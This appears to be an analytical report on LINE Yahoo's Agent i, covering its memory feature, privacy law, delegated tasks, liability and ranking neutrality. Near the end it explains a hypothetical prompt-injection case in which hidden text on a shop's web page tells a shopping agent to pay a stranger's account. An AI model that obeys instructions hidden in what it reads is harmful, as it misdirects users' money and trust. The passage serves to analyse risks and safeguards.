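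These limits are sensible, but the one on empathy relies on the method that the company's engineers consider fragile. Their blog post cites research in which small changes to a prompt, or to the order of its rules, altered a model's behaviour. None of the keynote's five guardrails would obviously catch a failure. If a user wants to cut off a friend after one argument and the agent warmly agrees, the reply contains no attack, personal data or plainly harmful text. Refusing to answer can also do harm, since a person in distress may need to hear about a helpline, and Yoshizawa did not say whether Agent i suggests one.

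Yoshizawa also said, 88 days after launch, that the company was watching usage and had not yet seen any user with such intense dependence. Yoshizawa did not define dependence, say how the company looks for it or say how many people use the relationship agent. LY Corporation had listed "prevention of excessive dependence" among its main AI risk areas by May 2025, so it had time to choose a way to measure it before launch.

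The statement would be easier to test if LINE Yahoo published how many people use the relationship agent for long periods every day, and how that number changes over several months. To find out whether users have stopped talking to friends, researchers would also need to survey the same people before they start using the agent and again later, because heavy users may have been lonely to begin with. Results by age would be especially useful. Kato told the panel that European consumer groups consider AI companionship riskiest in childhood, and LINE Yahoo's general terms let minors use its services with a parent's or guardian's consent. A lack of complaints would prove little. In a survey Kato cited, only about 3% of consumers who were unhappy with a contract complained, and someone who has come to depend on an agent may not be unhappy with it.

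### Who answers for a wrong answer

If the washing machine doesn't fit, the mistake could have come from the model, a shop's data or a web page. Magome asked whether the company that supplied the data is responsible. Yoshizawa replied that LINE Yahoo is responsible for providing the answer because it generates it. A site that publishes false or fraudulent information bears some responsibility for it, as does LINE Yahoo for citing it. Yoshizawa did not promise compensation, and added that countries were only beginning to debate these questions.

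This goes further than the company's general terms of use. Those terms don't guarantee that LY Corporation's services are accurate, and they tell people to use them at their own responsibility. They give third parties "any and all responsibility" for their own content, so they don't appear to accept the share of responsibility that Yoshizawa did. For ordinary negligence towards a consumer, the company limits compensation to the fees paid for the service. Agent i is free, so the limit appears to be zero. The limit doesn't apply to deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, and any separate terms for a particular service take priority. Japan's Consumer Contract Act also voids clauses that free a business from all liability to consumers, so a court might not accept a limit of zero.

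Kim and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy. That decision doesn't bind Japanese courts, and the chatbot was describing its own company's policy, whereas Agent i mostly describes other companies' products. A shopper who bought the wrong washing machine would probably do better to start with the shop's returns policy than with a legal claim.

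Yoshizawa told the panel that LINE Yahoo warns users not to take the AI's answers at face value because they are sometimes false. But the service is aimed mainly at people who are still learning to use AI, and they may be the least likely to open the cited page and check. Yoshizawa expected that as use spreads, some people would believe an answer because an AI gave it.

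## Memory and personal data

Agent i stores facts about a user and uses them in later conversations, which LINE Yahoo calls memory. Without it, users would have to repeat any personal details that affect which answer suits them. For example, someone who lives alone would have to say so each time they asked for a recipe, or they might get one that serves six.

### Four records of one purchase

Agent i's memory is long-term. Databricks' *AIエージェントメモリ*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes long-term memory, which keeps important information across conversations, from short-term memory, which holds the context of a single conversation. Agent i's memory also differs from the saved text of old chats and from the profile that LINE Yahoo uses to choose advertisements. The table shows what each record might contain after a parent uses Agent i to buy a child's football boots.

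| Record | Possible content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Context of the conversation | Everything said so far, including the boot size | Answering the next question |
| Chat history | The full text of the exchange | Letting the user reread it |
| Memory | "Has a child who plays football" | Fitting later answers to the user |
| Advertising profile | An interest in children's sports goods | Choosing advertisements |

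Deleting one of these records doesn't necessarily delete the others. Yahoo! JAPAN (2023) announced a page where signed-in users could choose which of their registered details and past activity it used for advertising. That page is almost three years older than Agent i, so a parent who turns off football advertisements there may still have football in Agent i's memory.

At the July hearing, Tanaka gave an everyday example of a purchase record being used badly. According to the minutes from 内閣府消費者委員会, Tanaka once bought a rice container online and began seeing recommendations for rice containers the following week, though few people need a second one. A system with a good memory would record that Tanaka already had a container and stop recommending them.

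### Release date and default setting

LINE Yahoo promised to give Agent i a memory feature by June 2026 and had probably released some version of it by mid-July, but the release date is unconfirmed. The best evidence is from 17 July, when Yoshizawa spoke of memory as a working feature, saying that the company was building memories from users' conversations and let users see everything the agent remembered.

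The other evidence is weaker. The company presented a design for long-term memory on 29 June, and ケータイ Watch's headline that day described the real-time gathering of memories as a new concept. Yoshizawa's slides list memory among Agent i's features, but under a heading about the value the company aims to provide. The same slide also lists follow-up after a purchase, which Agent i did not yet offer.

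Yoshizawa's phrase about deletion in the minutes, 削除できるようになります, is also ambiguous, because it can mean that users can delete memories now or that they will be able to later. The first meaning is more likely, because Yoshizawa then said the company had designed the feature so that users could check their memories and easily erase them.

LINE Yahoo's public statements also do not make clear whether memory is on by default. In its launch release, the company promised answers based on "users' activity and settings". "Settings" could mean an on/off switch or a user's stated preferences. Yoshizawa described people removing stored memories but mentioned no step in which they agreed beforehand. This suggests that memory is on unless the user objects, but a service that asked first could offer the same list and delete button. The default matters because the AI novices Agent i is aimed at may never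 open its settings.

### The Memory Bank

In its June keynote, LY Corporation called the system behind this feature a Memory Bank. A diagram shows an interface for reading user data, a summariser, a data store and a search engine. According to a second slide, the system should forget outdated or temporary memories, update changed preferences, retrieve relevant context and protect sensitive information. The slides give only these labels.

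The data comes from conversations and from what people do on LINE Yahoo's services. The summariser reduces it to short facts, which saves time and money because a model has to read everything the system sends with each question. Someone who exchanges 500 words with Agent i three times a week builds up 78,000 words of conversation a year, while fifty stored facts of ten words each total 500 words.

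When the user asks something new, the search engine looks for relevant facts. A request for sports socks should bring up the fact that the child plays football, but a question about tomorrow's rain probably shouldn't. If the child's feet grow from 22 to 23 centimetres, the system should replace the old size. Once Saturday has passed, it should also drop the fact that the parent needs boots by then.

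The summariser is a likely source of errors. For example, it might record that a customer has a child who plays football when she was actually shopping for her nephew. A mistake in a single answer usually affects only that conversation, but a mistake in memory could affect later suggestions, from holidays to recipes, until somebody notices it.

OpenAI describes a similar process for ChatGPT, called Dreaming, which runs in the background, combines information from many conversations and keeps the result up to date. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT knows about them, correct it, add to it and tell ChatGPT when to bring up a subject. For Agent i, Yoshizawa described only viewing and deleting memories. The aunt could delete the false memory, but she might then have to explain about her nephew again, and the summariser could get it wrong again.

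### The football boots, step by step

Yoshizawa gave the football boots example when Tanaka asked what LINE Yahoo means by a user's latent needs. The example involves two ways of finding these needs, only one of which requires memory.

Agent i's question about shin guards relies only on the current conversation. It would be just as useful if the user were new and Agent i kept no record of the exchange.

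Yoshizawa listed three facts that Agent i could keep after the conversation: the user has a child, the child wants to play football, and the user has bought football boots. More conversations add more facts. If the user mentions that the child has a younger brother, Agent i might later ask whether he would like to join in, and suggest a small, soft ball made for young children.

That suggestion could be welcome, but the example does not give the brother's age. Agent i would need his age, or an estimate of it, because a soft ball suits a three-year-old better than a ten-year-old. Yoshizawa said that memory still needed polishing, and the panel did not see Agent i produce the suggestion.

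The suggestion also combines facts that the parent gave for different reasons. The parent may have mentioned the younger boy when planning a day out and the football when buying boots. Someone could be happy for Agent i to store each fact but unsettled to see them combined in a sales suggestion. A list of separate memories doesn't show what the agent might infer from them.

### What users can control

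Tanaka also asked whether people could keep some needs to themselves. Tanaka pointed out that the same person may welcome a guess on one subject and resent it on another, or may let an agent use a fact in its answers but never want a third party to have it.

Yoshizawa replied that users can see everything Agent i remembers about them and delete what they don't want it to keep. Agent i also does not store health information, allergies or other particularly sensitive facts as memories "at present". Yoshizawa gave the example of a mother who asks about her own health in a separate conversation, but did not address third parties. These controls are useful, but they handle the cases below less well.

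Agent i's memory can hold information about people who have never used it. A parent's memory list, for example, can include a younger son, who can't see the list or delete the entry. The same would be true of a colleague whose divorce a user mentions while asking what to write in a card. LY Corporation's privacy policy states that the company may collect data about one person from another, such as a photo that shows a third party. The policy gives people rights over their own data, but the boy would have difficulty finding a memory filed under his parent's account as "younger son". The company may also refuse a request if disclosure would harm another person's rights, and showing him the entry could reveal what his parent had told the agent.

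Yoshizawa said that purchases can become memories, and these may imply sensitive facts. For example, a user who never mentions an illness may still buy blood sugar test strips every month. If Agent i stores those purchases, it has stored a strong hint of diabetes. A filter could exclude medical goods, but other goods can also hint at illness, though much less clearly. Gluten-free flour might mean that the user has coeliac disease, is expecting a guest who has it, or has a passing interest in baking.

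Japanese law does not fully close this gap. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information generally requires businesses to get consent before acquiring especially sensitive data, such as a medical history. Guidelines from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, exclude information that only lets someone guess at such a fact, such as the purchase of a book about religion. LINE Yahoo would therefore have to decide for itself how far its promise on health extends to purchases. A user could test this by buying only egg-free products for a month and then checking the memory list.

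The exclusion also means that a parent whose child is allergic to eggs would have to tell the recipe agent about the allergy each time, and forgetting could be dangerous. LINE Yahoo had a Beauty & Health agent by July, and the June keynote showed a healthcare agent among those it had or was developing. Such agents would be more useful with the information that memory leaves out, so the exclusion, which applies "at present", may change.

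If a user deletes the memory of the boots, the shop still has the order, which it needs to handle a return. The Memory Bank could then create the same memory again the next time it reads the order history. To prevent this, it would need to keep a note not to relearn the fact, which would itself be a small record of what the user wanted to remove. Neither Yoshizawa nor the keynote described how LINE Yahoo handles this.

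In its 2025 monitoring of large platforms, Japan's communications ministry (総務省) asked LINE Yahoo whether it still uses people's data for other purposes after they opt out of targeted advertisements. It also asked whether people can take with them the information that the company generates from what they provide, a description that would fit a memory. But the ministry's *利用者情報ワーキンググループ 2026年度ヒアリングシート* asks for answers from the standpoint of digital advertising, so it might not cover a memory that Agent i used only for its replies.

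### The privacy policy and linked accounts

LY Corporation's general policy covers all the personal data the company collects, but a service's own terms take priority where they differ. The Japanese version applies to users in Japan. The English version, which describes AI services only in general terms, allows the company to generate text and images from what people enter and to use their questions to improve the model that answers them. Deleting a memory may not undo an improvement the company has already made using the original question.

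LINE Yahoo promises that, in principle, it will use messages only to deliver them, unless users in certain countries give additional consent for other uses. This promise is easy to misread because it covers only messages to "specific recipients other than us". It applies if a woman writes to her sister on LINE about wanting to change jobs, but not if she asks Agent i for advice about it. LINE Yahoo is then the recipient and may use her question under its broader rules.

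Those rules also affect whether Tanaka can keep facts from third parties. LINE Yahoo may share personal data with its group companies and with subcontractors in countries including the United States and South Korea. It may give data to other partners for certain purposes after removing names, addresses, detailed locations and the content of LINE messages. When Agent i uses an outside supplier's model, any memory it adds to the question would also go to that supplier. The company's masking filter would probably not hide a phrase such as "has two sons".

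The policy sets no specific retention period for memories. LINE Yahoo keeps most personal data until the user deletes the account, and for a further period afterward. It also promises to delete data collected for a specific purpose within a reasonable time after fulfilling that purpose. A remembered boot size, for example, could fall under either rule. Users can ask to see, correct or erase their data as far as the law allows. The company stores Japanese users' data in Japan and the United States.

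Users can also link the two accounts that Agent i accepts, LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN. When LY Corporation launched its LYP Premium membership in November 2023, it required members to link their accounts to get the full benefits, including unlimited stickers on LINE and extra reward points for shopping on Yahoo! JAPAN. The company uses data from linked accounts to improve services, develop new ones and distribute advertisements. Members who linked their accounts at that time did so more than two years before Agent i existed, so they are unlikely to have considered an AI's memory.

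Linking could make memory more useful, since the parent might chat on LINE and shop on Yahoo! JAPAN. Users can unlink their accounts at any time, but the 2023 release doesn't explain what happens to conclusions the company has already drawn from the combined data. This would matter in practice if the agent had learned about the boots from one account and the brother from the other. LY Corporation's notice to advertisers gives the user's question and the AI's answer as the basis for placing test advertisements, and does not mention memory.

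### When a message leaves an encrypted chat

Japan gives private messages stronger protection than most personal data. Article 21 of the Constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications, and Article 4 of the Telecommunications Business Act prohibits violating the secrecy of messages that a telecoms operator handles. The protection covers who contacted whom and when, as well as the content. An operator generally needs clear and specific consent to use this information for another purpose, so a clause in its general terms is not normally enough.

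LINE also protects message content with end-to-end encryption called Letter Sealing, which has been on by default for text messages since 2016. The sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the phones of the people in the chat can unscramble it. LINE Yahoo cannot read the message as it passes through its servers, but under the privacy policy it still records details such as the recipient and the time.

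An AI on a server can't read an end-to-end encrypted message, so if someone in a chat asks it to suggest a reply, their phone has to send a readable copy. The connection to the server can still keep outsiders from reading that copy, but LINE Yahoo can read it. The encryption between the people in the chat has worked as intended, but one of them has shared the conversation with the company.

A LINE feature that draws on up to 300 recent messages in a chat, described by Web担当者Forum, a Japanese site for web marketers, may use other people's messages without their knowledge. So may the planned Mood Analysis feature. The person who turns on such a feature can consent for themselves, but other people will usually have written half or more of the messages. In its launch release, LY Corporation did not explain where the analysis would take place or whether those people would have a say.

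LINE Yahoo has at least two ways to reduce the exposure. It could run the AI on the phone, as proposed in the June keynote for privacy-sensitive tasks. It could also use a confidential virtual machine, a protected part of a server that keeps data encrypted in working memory, so that other software and the server's operators shouldn't be able to read it. Newspie's *LY Corporation 技術大會 Tech-Verse 2026 於 6/29 登場,全面聚焦 AI 與前瞻應用* (2026) lists a talk by the company on using such machines for AI features. It isn't clear from the talk's title whether those features include Agent i or its memory.

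### The 2023 leak

On 27 November 2023, LINE Yahoo disclosed that an intruder had accessed about 440,000 items of personal data, about 300,000 of them relating to LINE users. It later raised the total to about 520,000. According to the company, the data did not include the text of chats, bank details or card numbers, but it did include some records protected by the secrecy of communications.

Malware had infected a computer at a contractor that worked for both LINE Yahoo and NAVER Cloud. NAVER Cloud is part of NAVER, the South Korean internet group that owns LINE Yahoo's parent company jointly with SoftBank. LINE Yahoo's and NAVER Cloud's systems were connected and shared a way of checking staff logins, so the intruder could get from one network into the other without having to break LINE's encryption.

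The communications ministry issued administrative guidance, a formal request for improvement, to LINE Yahoo on 5 March 2024. It found the company's response inadequate and issued further guidance on 16 April. The ministry wanted LINE Yahoo to separate its systems from NAVER's, supervise contractors more closely and review its relationship with NAVER, including the shareholding. The Personal Information Protection Commission also made a recommendation on 28 March. LINE Yahoo promised to separate the systems and to end or reduce the work it outsourced to NAVER.

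The leak is poor evidence about the security of the Memory Bank, which LINE Yahoo designed later, but it does raise the question of who can access stored data. A memory list is short, readable and already sorted by person, so it would be far easier for a thief to use than millions of raw search records. Encrypting messages between phones would not protect the list, because Agent i has to be able to read it. Its security therefore depends heavily on which employees and contractors have access, and LINE Yahoo has not published that for Agent i. The company's privacy policy still includes South Korea among the places where subcontractors may handle personal data.

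## Acting for the user: from notifications to purchases

People can use an AI agent for anything from checking the weather to spending their money. As an agent does more on its own, its mistakes usually become harder to undo. A user can ignore a bad restaurant suggestion but may be unable to recover a payment sent to a stranger.

### A scale of delegation

The five-level scale below is for comparing functions, and runs from answering a question to spending the user's money. LINE Yahoo does not use it.

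| Level | What the AI does | Agent i functions | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Gives facts, an analysis or a summary | Weather, meal management, chat summaries | Decides whether to rely on the answer |
| Recommending | Narrows down a choice | Shopping, Outings, Finance, recipes from photos | Chooses, then buys, books or trades |
| Monitoring and notifying | Looks out for information and sends an alert | Task function | Says what to look for and acts on the alert |
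| Coordinating | Helps several people agree on a plan | Scheduling agent, "onegai" in LINE chats | Settles their own reply and agrees to the plan |
| Booking or buying | Commits the user to a contract or payment | Apparently none by early December 2026 | Should approve the order before the agent places it |

LINE Yahoo released meal management, one of the newer functions, on 28 October, according to ケータイ Watch. Users send a photo of a meal, and the AI analyses its calories and nutrients. They can also keep a daily record from a LINE chat by linking a LINE Official Account. The function records what users eat but doesn't order food for them, so it ranks low on the scale from notifications to purchases.

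The scale measures how much the user delegates to the agent, but the possible harm also depends on the subject, so a lower level isn't always safer. A wrong answer about whether a dish contains peanuts could do far more harm than buying an unwanted bottle of cooking oil.

### The task function

LINE Yahoo released Agent i's task function on 11 September 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフーの「Agent i」、AIが自律的に情報収集する「タスク機能」リリース* (2026). The user specifies what information they want, and Agent i collects it on its own and sends a notification. The function works in the LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN apps and on Yahoo! JAPAN's smartphone website.

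With a task, someone waiting for concert tickets, for example, should only have to ask Agent i once, instead of asking every few days whether tickets have gone on sale. Agent i alerts the user, who then has to open the ticket site and buy a seat. Agent i doesn't commit the user to anything, so there is little to confirm once the task is running.

How often Agent i checks for news and how users can cancel a task are both unconfirmed. Switching off notifications in the phone's settings would stop the alerts, but Agent i might keep collecting news in the background, so a cautious user would find out how to cancel a task before setting up many.

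Missed alerts are harder to notice than false ones. A fan alerted to a ticket sale that isn't happening finds out on opening the site, but a fan who gets no alert can't tell whether Agent i missed the sale or tickets aren't available yet. The task function is therefore better for things that are nice to know than for a deadline that would have serious consequences if missed.

Two weeks before the release, LINE Yahoo demonstrated a prototype information tracker. According to CoRRiENTE, the user presses a button marked "track" and the AI collects and summarizes later developments. The tracker is similar to the task function, but it is unclear whether it became part of that function or remains a separate product.

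### The scheduling agent

The scheduling agent deals with other people as well as information. LINE Yahoo released it on 5 October through LINE Labs, only in Japan. The fullest account is *日本LINE又推新功能！約朋友聚會不用再喬時間 AI還能自動查行事曆* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報).

The organiser switches the feature on in LINE Labs, opens it from below the message box in a chat and types something like "I'd like to have dinner together next week". The AI suggests an event name, dates and times. The organiser can then ask for weekends only, or for dates that avoid existing plans.

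Everyone invited marks each date with a circle for yes, a triangle for maybe or a cross for no. Anyone who chooses "leave it to AI" has the agent check their LINE calendar, and their phone's calendar if they have linked the two. It suggests a circle if the time is free, a triangle if there is something just before or after, and a cross if the event overlaps with another. According to Liberty Times, it doesn't look at anyone else's calendar.

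These are only suggested replies, which is sensible because a calendar is an incomplete record of a person's time. A father who puts his children to bed every night probably hasn't put that in his calendar, so the agent would treat his evening as free. It could also suggest a triangle because a dentist's appointment ends an hour before the meal, even if the dentist is close to the restaurant.

The agent posts a reminder in the chat 24 hours before the deadline for replies. If no date suits everyone, it looks for a change that would help. Suppose four friends are choosing between three evenings. Only Sho can't come on Friday, and two people can't come on each of the other evenings. The agent can tell Sho that everyone could meet on Friday if Sho were free. Sho then decides whether to change the reply.

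That could save a long exchange of messages, but it also puts pressure on Sho, who may have kept Friday free for a haircut or for a hospital visit that the others don't know about. It is unclear whether they see the suggestion too. If they do, Sho might have to explain a "no" to the whole group.

Once everyone has replied or the deadline has passed, the AI recommends a date, which nobody has to accept. After the group settles on a date, users can add the event to their LINE calendars from the results screen. People who don't want the AI to read their calendar can fill in the replies themselves. The organiser may be able to cancel the process midway, but this is unconfirmed.

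### Calling Agent i into a chat

LINE Yahoo launched "onegai" ("request") on 7 December 2026, according to CoRRiENTE and ケータイ Watch. The feature lets people bring Agent i into a group or one-to-one chat with friends or family.

According to CoRRiENTE, a user taps "onegai" below the message box, or types @ and selects Agent i, then writes a request. The AI reads what it needs from up to 300 of the latest text messages and posts its answer in the chat. It reads the conversation only when somebody asks, so there is no continuing task to stop, although everyone in the chat can already see any answer it has posted.

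If friends have been discussing a weekend away, one of them can ask Agent i to plan a two-day trip from Tokyo. It can take the dates, budget and preferred places from their messages and suggest a plan with the route and travel time. For a year-end party, it can list the jobs and divide them among the guests, but whoever is assigned to book the restaurant still has to make the booking. It also makes images and helps with LINE's calendar, polls and shared notes.

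Another suggested use is summarising missed messages. The 300-message limit is enough to cover a month of a family chat with ten text messages a day, but only two days of a club chat with 150 a day. A club member returning from a week's holiday would therefore miss most of the discussion even after reading the summary.

The AI also reads only text. People on LINE often reply with a sticker, so the agent may not know that someone has agreed to bring the drinks. It would also miss a departure time that appears only in a photo of a train ticket.

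Everyone in the chat sees both the request and the answer, so nobody has to copy the answer into the group, and the others can correct mistakes. This makes it less suitable for plans that someone in the chat shouldn't see, such as a surprise party. The others also learn that someone has used the AI, but perhaps only after it has read their messages, which raises concerns about the secrecy of communications.

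LINE Yahoo requires users to check its terms and the consent covering use of their information. It also limits the number of requests. The feature doesn't work in OpenChat (LINE's public chat rooms), Keep Memo (where people save notes to themselves), or chats with Official Accounts. The last exclusion matters for bookings because a group would want to book in its chat with a restaurant or salon's Official Account.

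### What the iPhone app adds

The separate app released on 10 November made Agent i quicker to open but added few new capabilities. According to CoRRiENTE, people can open it from the home screen of an iPhone or iPad, start a new chat from a widget, and use images or speech as input. The app also sends notifications linked to the task function.

The notifications are the most relevant addition, because monitoring is useful only if alerts reach the user in time. Voice input should help people who find it hard to type on a small screen, but the app still needs separate permission and technical connections before it can spend their money.

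### Promises and the missing purchase

In April, LY Corporation promised a feature that would handle "complex tasks on behalf of users" around June 2026. The task function is the most likely candidate. If so, it came 73 days after the end of June, and it collects information, which is modest for a complex task.

The scheduling agent fits the description better, because it must track several people, dates and replies. But LY Corporation listed it separately and promised it would handle everything from proposing dates to finalising the schedule. The released version covers most of that process, though the AI recommends the final date and people apparently still have to agree on it.

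LINE Yahoo's larger promise, which had no date, was to connect Agent i to Official Accounts so that it could support users from reservations and purchases through to follow-up. The company was already discussing this kind of service before the launch. In Travel Voice's *LINE Yahoo integrates communication windows into AI agents*, it describes a platform on which agents independently guide customers through purchases and reservations.

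Agent i apparently could not complete a booking or payment itself by early December 2026. In July, Yoshizawa said the company wanted to make purchases and bookings smoother in future, and none of the functions described above places an order. This inference rests partly on the lack of an announcement, so it can't rule out a small trial. But LINE Yahoo had been promising this ability since April and would have had good reason to announce it.

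Two other products leave the final step to the user. LINE Yahoo planned an AI Shopping Memo that would turn a shopping list into a selection of products from Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping, which the user could then buy immediately. With the website guide shown in August, the user still does the clicking.

According to the minutes from 内閣府消費者委員会, Kato told the July hearing that Amazon's AI could already buy things and arrange schedules, and that OpenAI reportedly had software that could shop online by itself. Agent i's lack of a purchase step is therefore probably due more to caution or unfinished connections to shops than to a general limit of the technology.

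Yoshizawa told the panel that LINE Yahoo leaves the final decision to buy to the consumer, but Yoshizawa's slides list carrying out bookings, purchases and follow-up among the company's aims. These can both be true if the user approves an order and the agent then places it. That also depends on what the user sees before approving, which LINE Yahoo had not described. Two of Kato's hypothetical cases show why this information matters.

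### A missed deadline for returning a laptop

In the first case, a man called Taro buys a laptop online and finds the screen is faulty. He asks an AI agent to return it and get a refund. The agent applies for the return and contacts the seller's customer service, but makes a mistake and misses the seller's deadline for completing the return.

Kato asked who would be responsible, when a person should have taken over, and where Taro could take the dispute next. No released Agent i function appears able to put Taro in this position, because he would have to contact the seller himself. The case concerns the help after a purchase that LINE Yahoo hopes to offer. Yoshizawa told the panel that, since the agent helps people choose a product, the company would also like it to help when the product doesn't arrive or is the wrong one.

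A smaller version of the problem already exists. Agent i could give Taro the wrong deadline for returning the laptop, or fail to alert him after he sets a task to watch for news about a recall. In both cases he would still control the return and could check the date on the seller's website.

Asking Taro to confirm each action would not have prevented the mistake in Kato's case. Confirmation lets a user block unwanted actions, but the mistake here was the agent's failure to do something he wanted. He needed a warning while there was still time to act. If the seller allowed seven days for returns, the agent could hand the case back to Taro on the fourth day unless the seller had accepted the return. Taro would then have three days to phone and a copy of every message the agent had sent.

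The scheduling agent's 24-hour reminder is a simple form of this protection. For a return, one day's notice could be too short, especially if the deadline falls on a Sunday and the seller's phone line is closed.

The agent may also have to deal with another AI. Kato had examined 50 summaries of complaints to Japan's consumer advice centres, and in some, a company's automated customer service had not solved the problem. Kato also showed the panel a chart from a Japanese association of consumer affairs professionals that separates the customer service decisions AI can make from those that need a person. Taro's agent would need to make a similar distinction, or it might keep messaging the seller's chatbot until the deadline passed.

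Responsibility is less clear for actions than for answers. Yoshizawa accepted that LINE Yahoo was responsible for the answers Agent i generates, but did not discuss who would pay if the agent failed to return a laptop.

### A hidden instruction and a spoken "yes"

In Kato's other case, a woman called Hanako restocks her fridge by talking to an agent on her phone because typing on the small screen is difficult. She has set up mobile payments so that the agent can send money as soon as she says "yes". One day she asks it to find the cheapest cooking oil and order a case.

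The agent searches several shops' websites. One page contains a message, hidden from people, telling AI agents to send the payment to a particular account. The agent mistakes this for part of the order and asks Hanako to confirm the payment. She says "yes", as she always does. The money goes to a stranger and the oil never arrives.

This is prompt injection, and LINE Yahoo's guardrail against it will miss some attacks. In a written question, Maruyama asked whether agents are harder to deceive than people who search for themselves. Yoshizawa replied about people who trust AI too much, which doesn't settle the question. The agent is easier to deceive with hidden text, at least, because a human shopper wouldn't see the instruction. An agent might do better than a person against other tricks, such as a fake discount that becomes obvious when the agent compares 20 shops.

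The theft in Kato's case requires an agent that can send money, which is only a planned function of Agent i. The deception could happen before that function launches, because Agent i already reads web pages. An instruction hidden in a page could, in principle, make it recommend a fraudulent shop or send an alert with a link to one. The user would still have to enter the payment details and might notice something wrong then, but they might be less suspicious of a shop that Agent i had recommended.

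Text in a LINE chat could mislead Agent i in a similar way. Suppose someone copies a long advertisement into a family chat without noticing an instruction near the end. If a relative then asks Agent i to summarise the chat, it will read the advertisement along with the family's messages. This would probably just produce a bad summary, because the feature posts an answer and apparently can't pay anyone.

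Hanako confirmed the payment, so it would have met a rule that required only human approval. Kato did not give the wording of the agent's question. If it was "Shall I pay 3,000 yen for the oil?", Hanako had no way to discover the problem. A useful question would have included the account holder's name and a warning that she had never paid this person before.

Those details should come directly from the payment service. The agent had already mistaken the attacker's instruction for part of the order, so its summary of the payment could contain the same mistake. If the details are read aloud, someone putting away the shopping could easily miss a long account name. For a first payment to any recipient, it would be safer to show the details on the screen and require a tap.

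### Human confirmation and the right to contest

Confirmation would work better in the car insurance case that Kato also presented. Taro had given his agent three rules: cancel any service whose price rose by more than 10%, switch to a competitor that was cheaper and better rated, and don't share his personal data with third parties. When his insurer raised its price, the agent moved him to another company and told him afterwards.

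The second and third rules conflict, although Kato did not mention this. A new insurer would normally need Taro's name and details about his car, so the agent could hardly follow the second rule without breaking the third. If the agent had asked Taro before switching, he could have noticed the conflict and decided which rule mattered more.

People can't give every small decision the same attention, though. If an agent buys 15 items a week and asks about each one, the user gets 780 questions a year. If it asks once per weekly order, the user gets 52 and is more likely to read them. The agent could also ask for a more careful check of anything unusual, such as a new payee, a much larger bill or a contract that renews automatically. For a regular order of milk from the usual shop, a spending limit may be enough.

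In comments read out at the hearing, Sakashita described LINE Yahoo's choice not to let the AI make final decisions as one response to Kato's concerns. Sakashita argued that agents need different rules from earlier generative AI because they may go on to help people buy things. The subjects for those rules included the limits of an agent's authority, a final check by a person, and whether to make human involvement compulsory. Sakashita also wanted providers to be able to explain high-risk transactions, and asked whether consumers can contest an agent's decisions.

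Compulsory checks would slow down the routine purchases that people most want to delegate, and Hanako's case shows that a careless check can give a false sense of safety. Checks are easier to justify for an insurance contract than for a carton of milk. A right to contest a decision is useful for both, because it still helps after a check has failed. It could also cover Taro's laptop, where there was no bad purchase to stop.

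That right would be of little use without evidence. Hanako could not see the hidden message, and the attacker could remove it from the page before she complained. The company running the agent might have the only record of what the agent read and the question it asked her. Kato argued that consumers should have to prove less to get redress when an AI has undermined their independent decisions. Such a rule would be easier to apply if the company kept those records and showed them to the customer on request.

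Tanaka explained why many people might never complain about a mistaken order. They may think a small one isn't worth the trouble, or blame themselves because they said "yes". But if an agent wrongly spent 300 yen for each of 100,000 users, they would lose 30 million yen in total.

Kato replied that people need to learn to recognise such harm through schools and public information campaigns. Education would help some of them, but the company could much more easily see that 100,000 customers had the same unexplained charge. It could look for such patterns and refund everyone affected, including people who never complained. Yoshizawa did not commit LINE Yahoo to a compulsory final check, a way to appeal or automatic refunds. The company will need to settle these questions before Agent i starts buying things.

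## Neutral recommendations, advertising and revenue

Agent i can't yet make purchases for users, but it already affects how they spend money. Someone who asks for a kettle sees a few products out of thousands, and LINE Yahoo could earn money from that selection in several ways. At the July hearing, after the company's promotional video showed a suggested Mother's Day present and its price, Kato asked what kept the company neutral when its agent picked that product, according to the minutes from 内閣府消費者委員会.

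### Four meanings of "neutral"

"Neutral" can mean at least four things. It can mean that no manufacturer or shop can buy a position in the list. It can mean that LINE Yahoo doesn't favour its own shops, so a kettle on Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping is treated the same as one on a rival site. It can mean that little-known products are treated equally, so a small maker's kettle has the same chance as an equally good bestseller. It can also mean that the recommendation serves the person who asked, even when the best advice is to keep the old kettle.

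An agent can meet some of these standards and fail others. If it ranked kettles only by price, it would accept no payment for its rankings and favour no shop, but it might recommend a heavy kettle to someone with weak wrists.

Yoshizawa told Kato in reply that LINE Yahoo does not take money from businesses to favour them and does not choose products to benefit its own business.

### A ranking that nobody paid for

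Yoshizawa also said that Agent i ranks the products that match the user's needs by past purchases, clicks and ratings, then shows several from the top. Kato asked whether anyone intervened in the order, and Yoshizawa replied that neither staff nor other interested parties manipulate it.

This rules out an employee moving a product they favour up the list, but people still design the ranking. Engineers have to decide how much a purchase counts compared with a click, and a formula that rewarded fast delivery, for example, would help large shops even if nobody changed the rank of an individual product. Yoshizawa did not tell the panel how the factors are weighted. In written comments, Sakashita credited LINE Yahoo with disclosing part of its logic but still asked how it would guarantee neutrality.

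In this invented example, three kettles meet a user's needs equally well. A formula, also invented, gives each kettle up to 40 points for purchases and up to 30 for clicks, both relative to the highest figure in the list, and up to 30 for its rating out of five.

| Invented kettle | Purchases | Clicks | Average rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from a famous brand | 1,000 | 20,000 | 4.1 | 94.6 |
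| B, from a medium-sized brand | 400 | 10,000 | 4.3 | 56.8 |
| C, from a small maker | 24 | 400 | 4.8 | 30.4 |

C comes last because few people have seen it, even though it has the best rating. Of the people who clicked on it, 6% bought it, compared with 5% for A and 4% for B. If Agent i shows only the top two, C gets no new clicks and falls further behind.

Popularity is still useful evidence. C's 6% comes from only 24 purchases, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 8%. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve one place in the list for a product with promising results but few clicks. Yoshizawa did not mention doing this. In its launch release, LY Corporation promised "diverse options and opportunities for new discoveries", which will be difficult to deliver if popularity decides most of the order.

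Judging by the company's description, little-known products therefore probably do not get equal treatment. They have a better chance when the request is detailed. If C is the only kettle that pours slowly enough for pour-over coffee, asking for that feature should bring it up, even if few people have bought it. Someone who only taps the ready-made options is more likely to get A.

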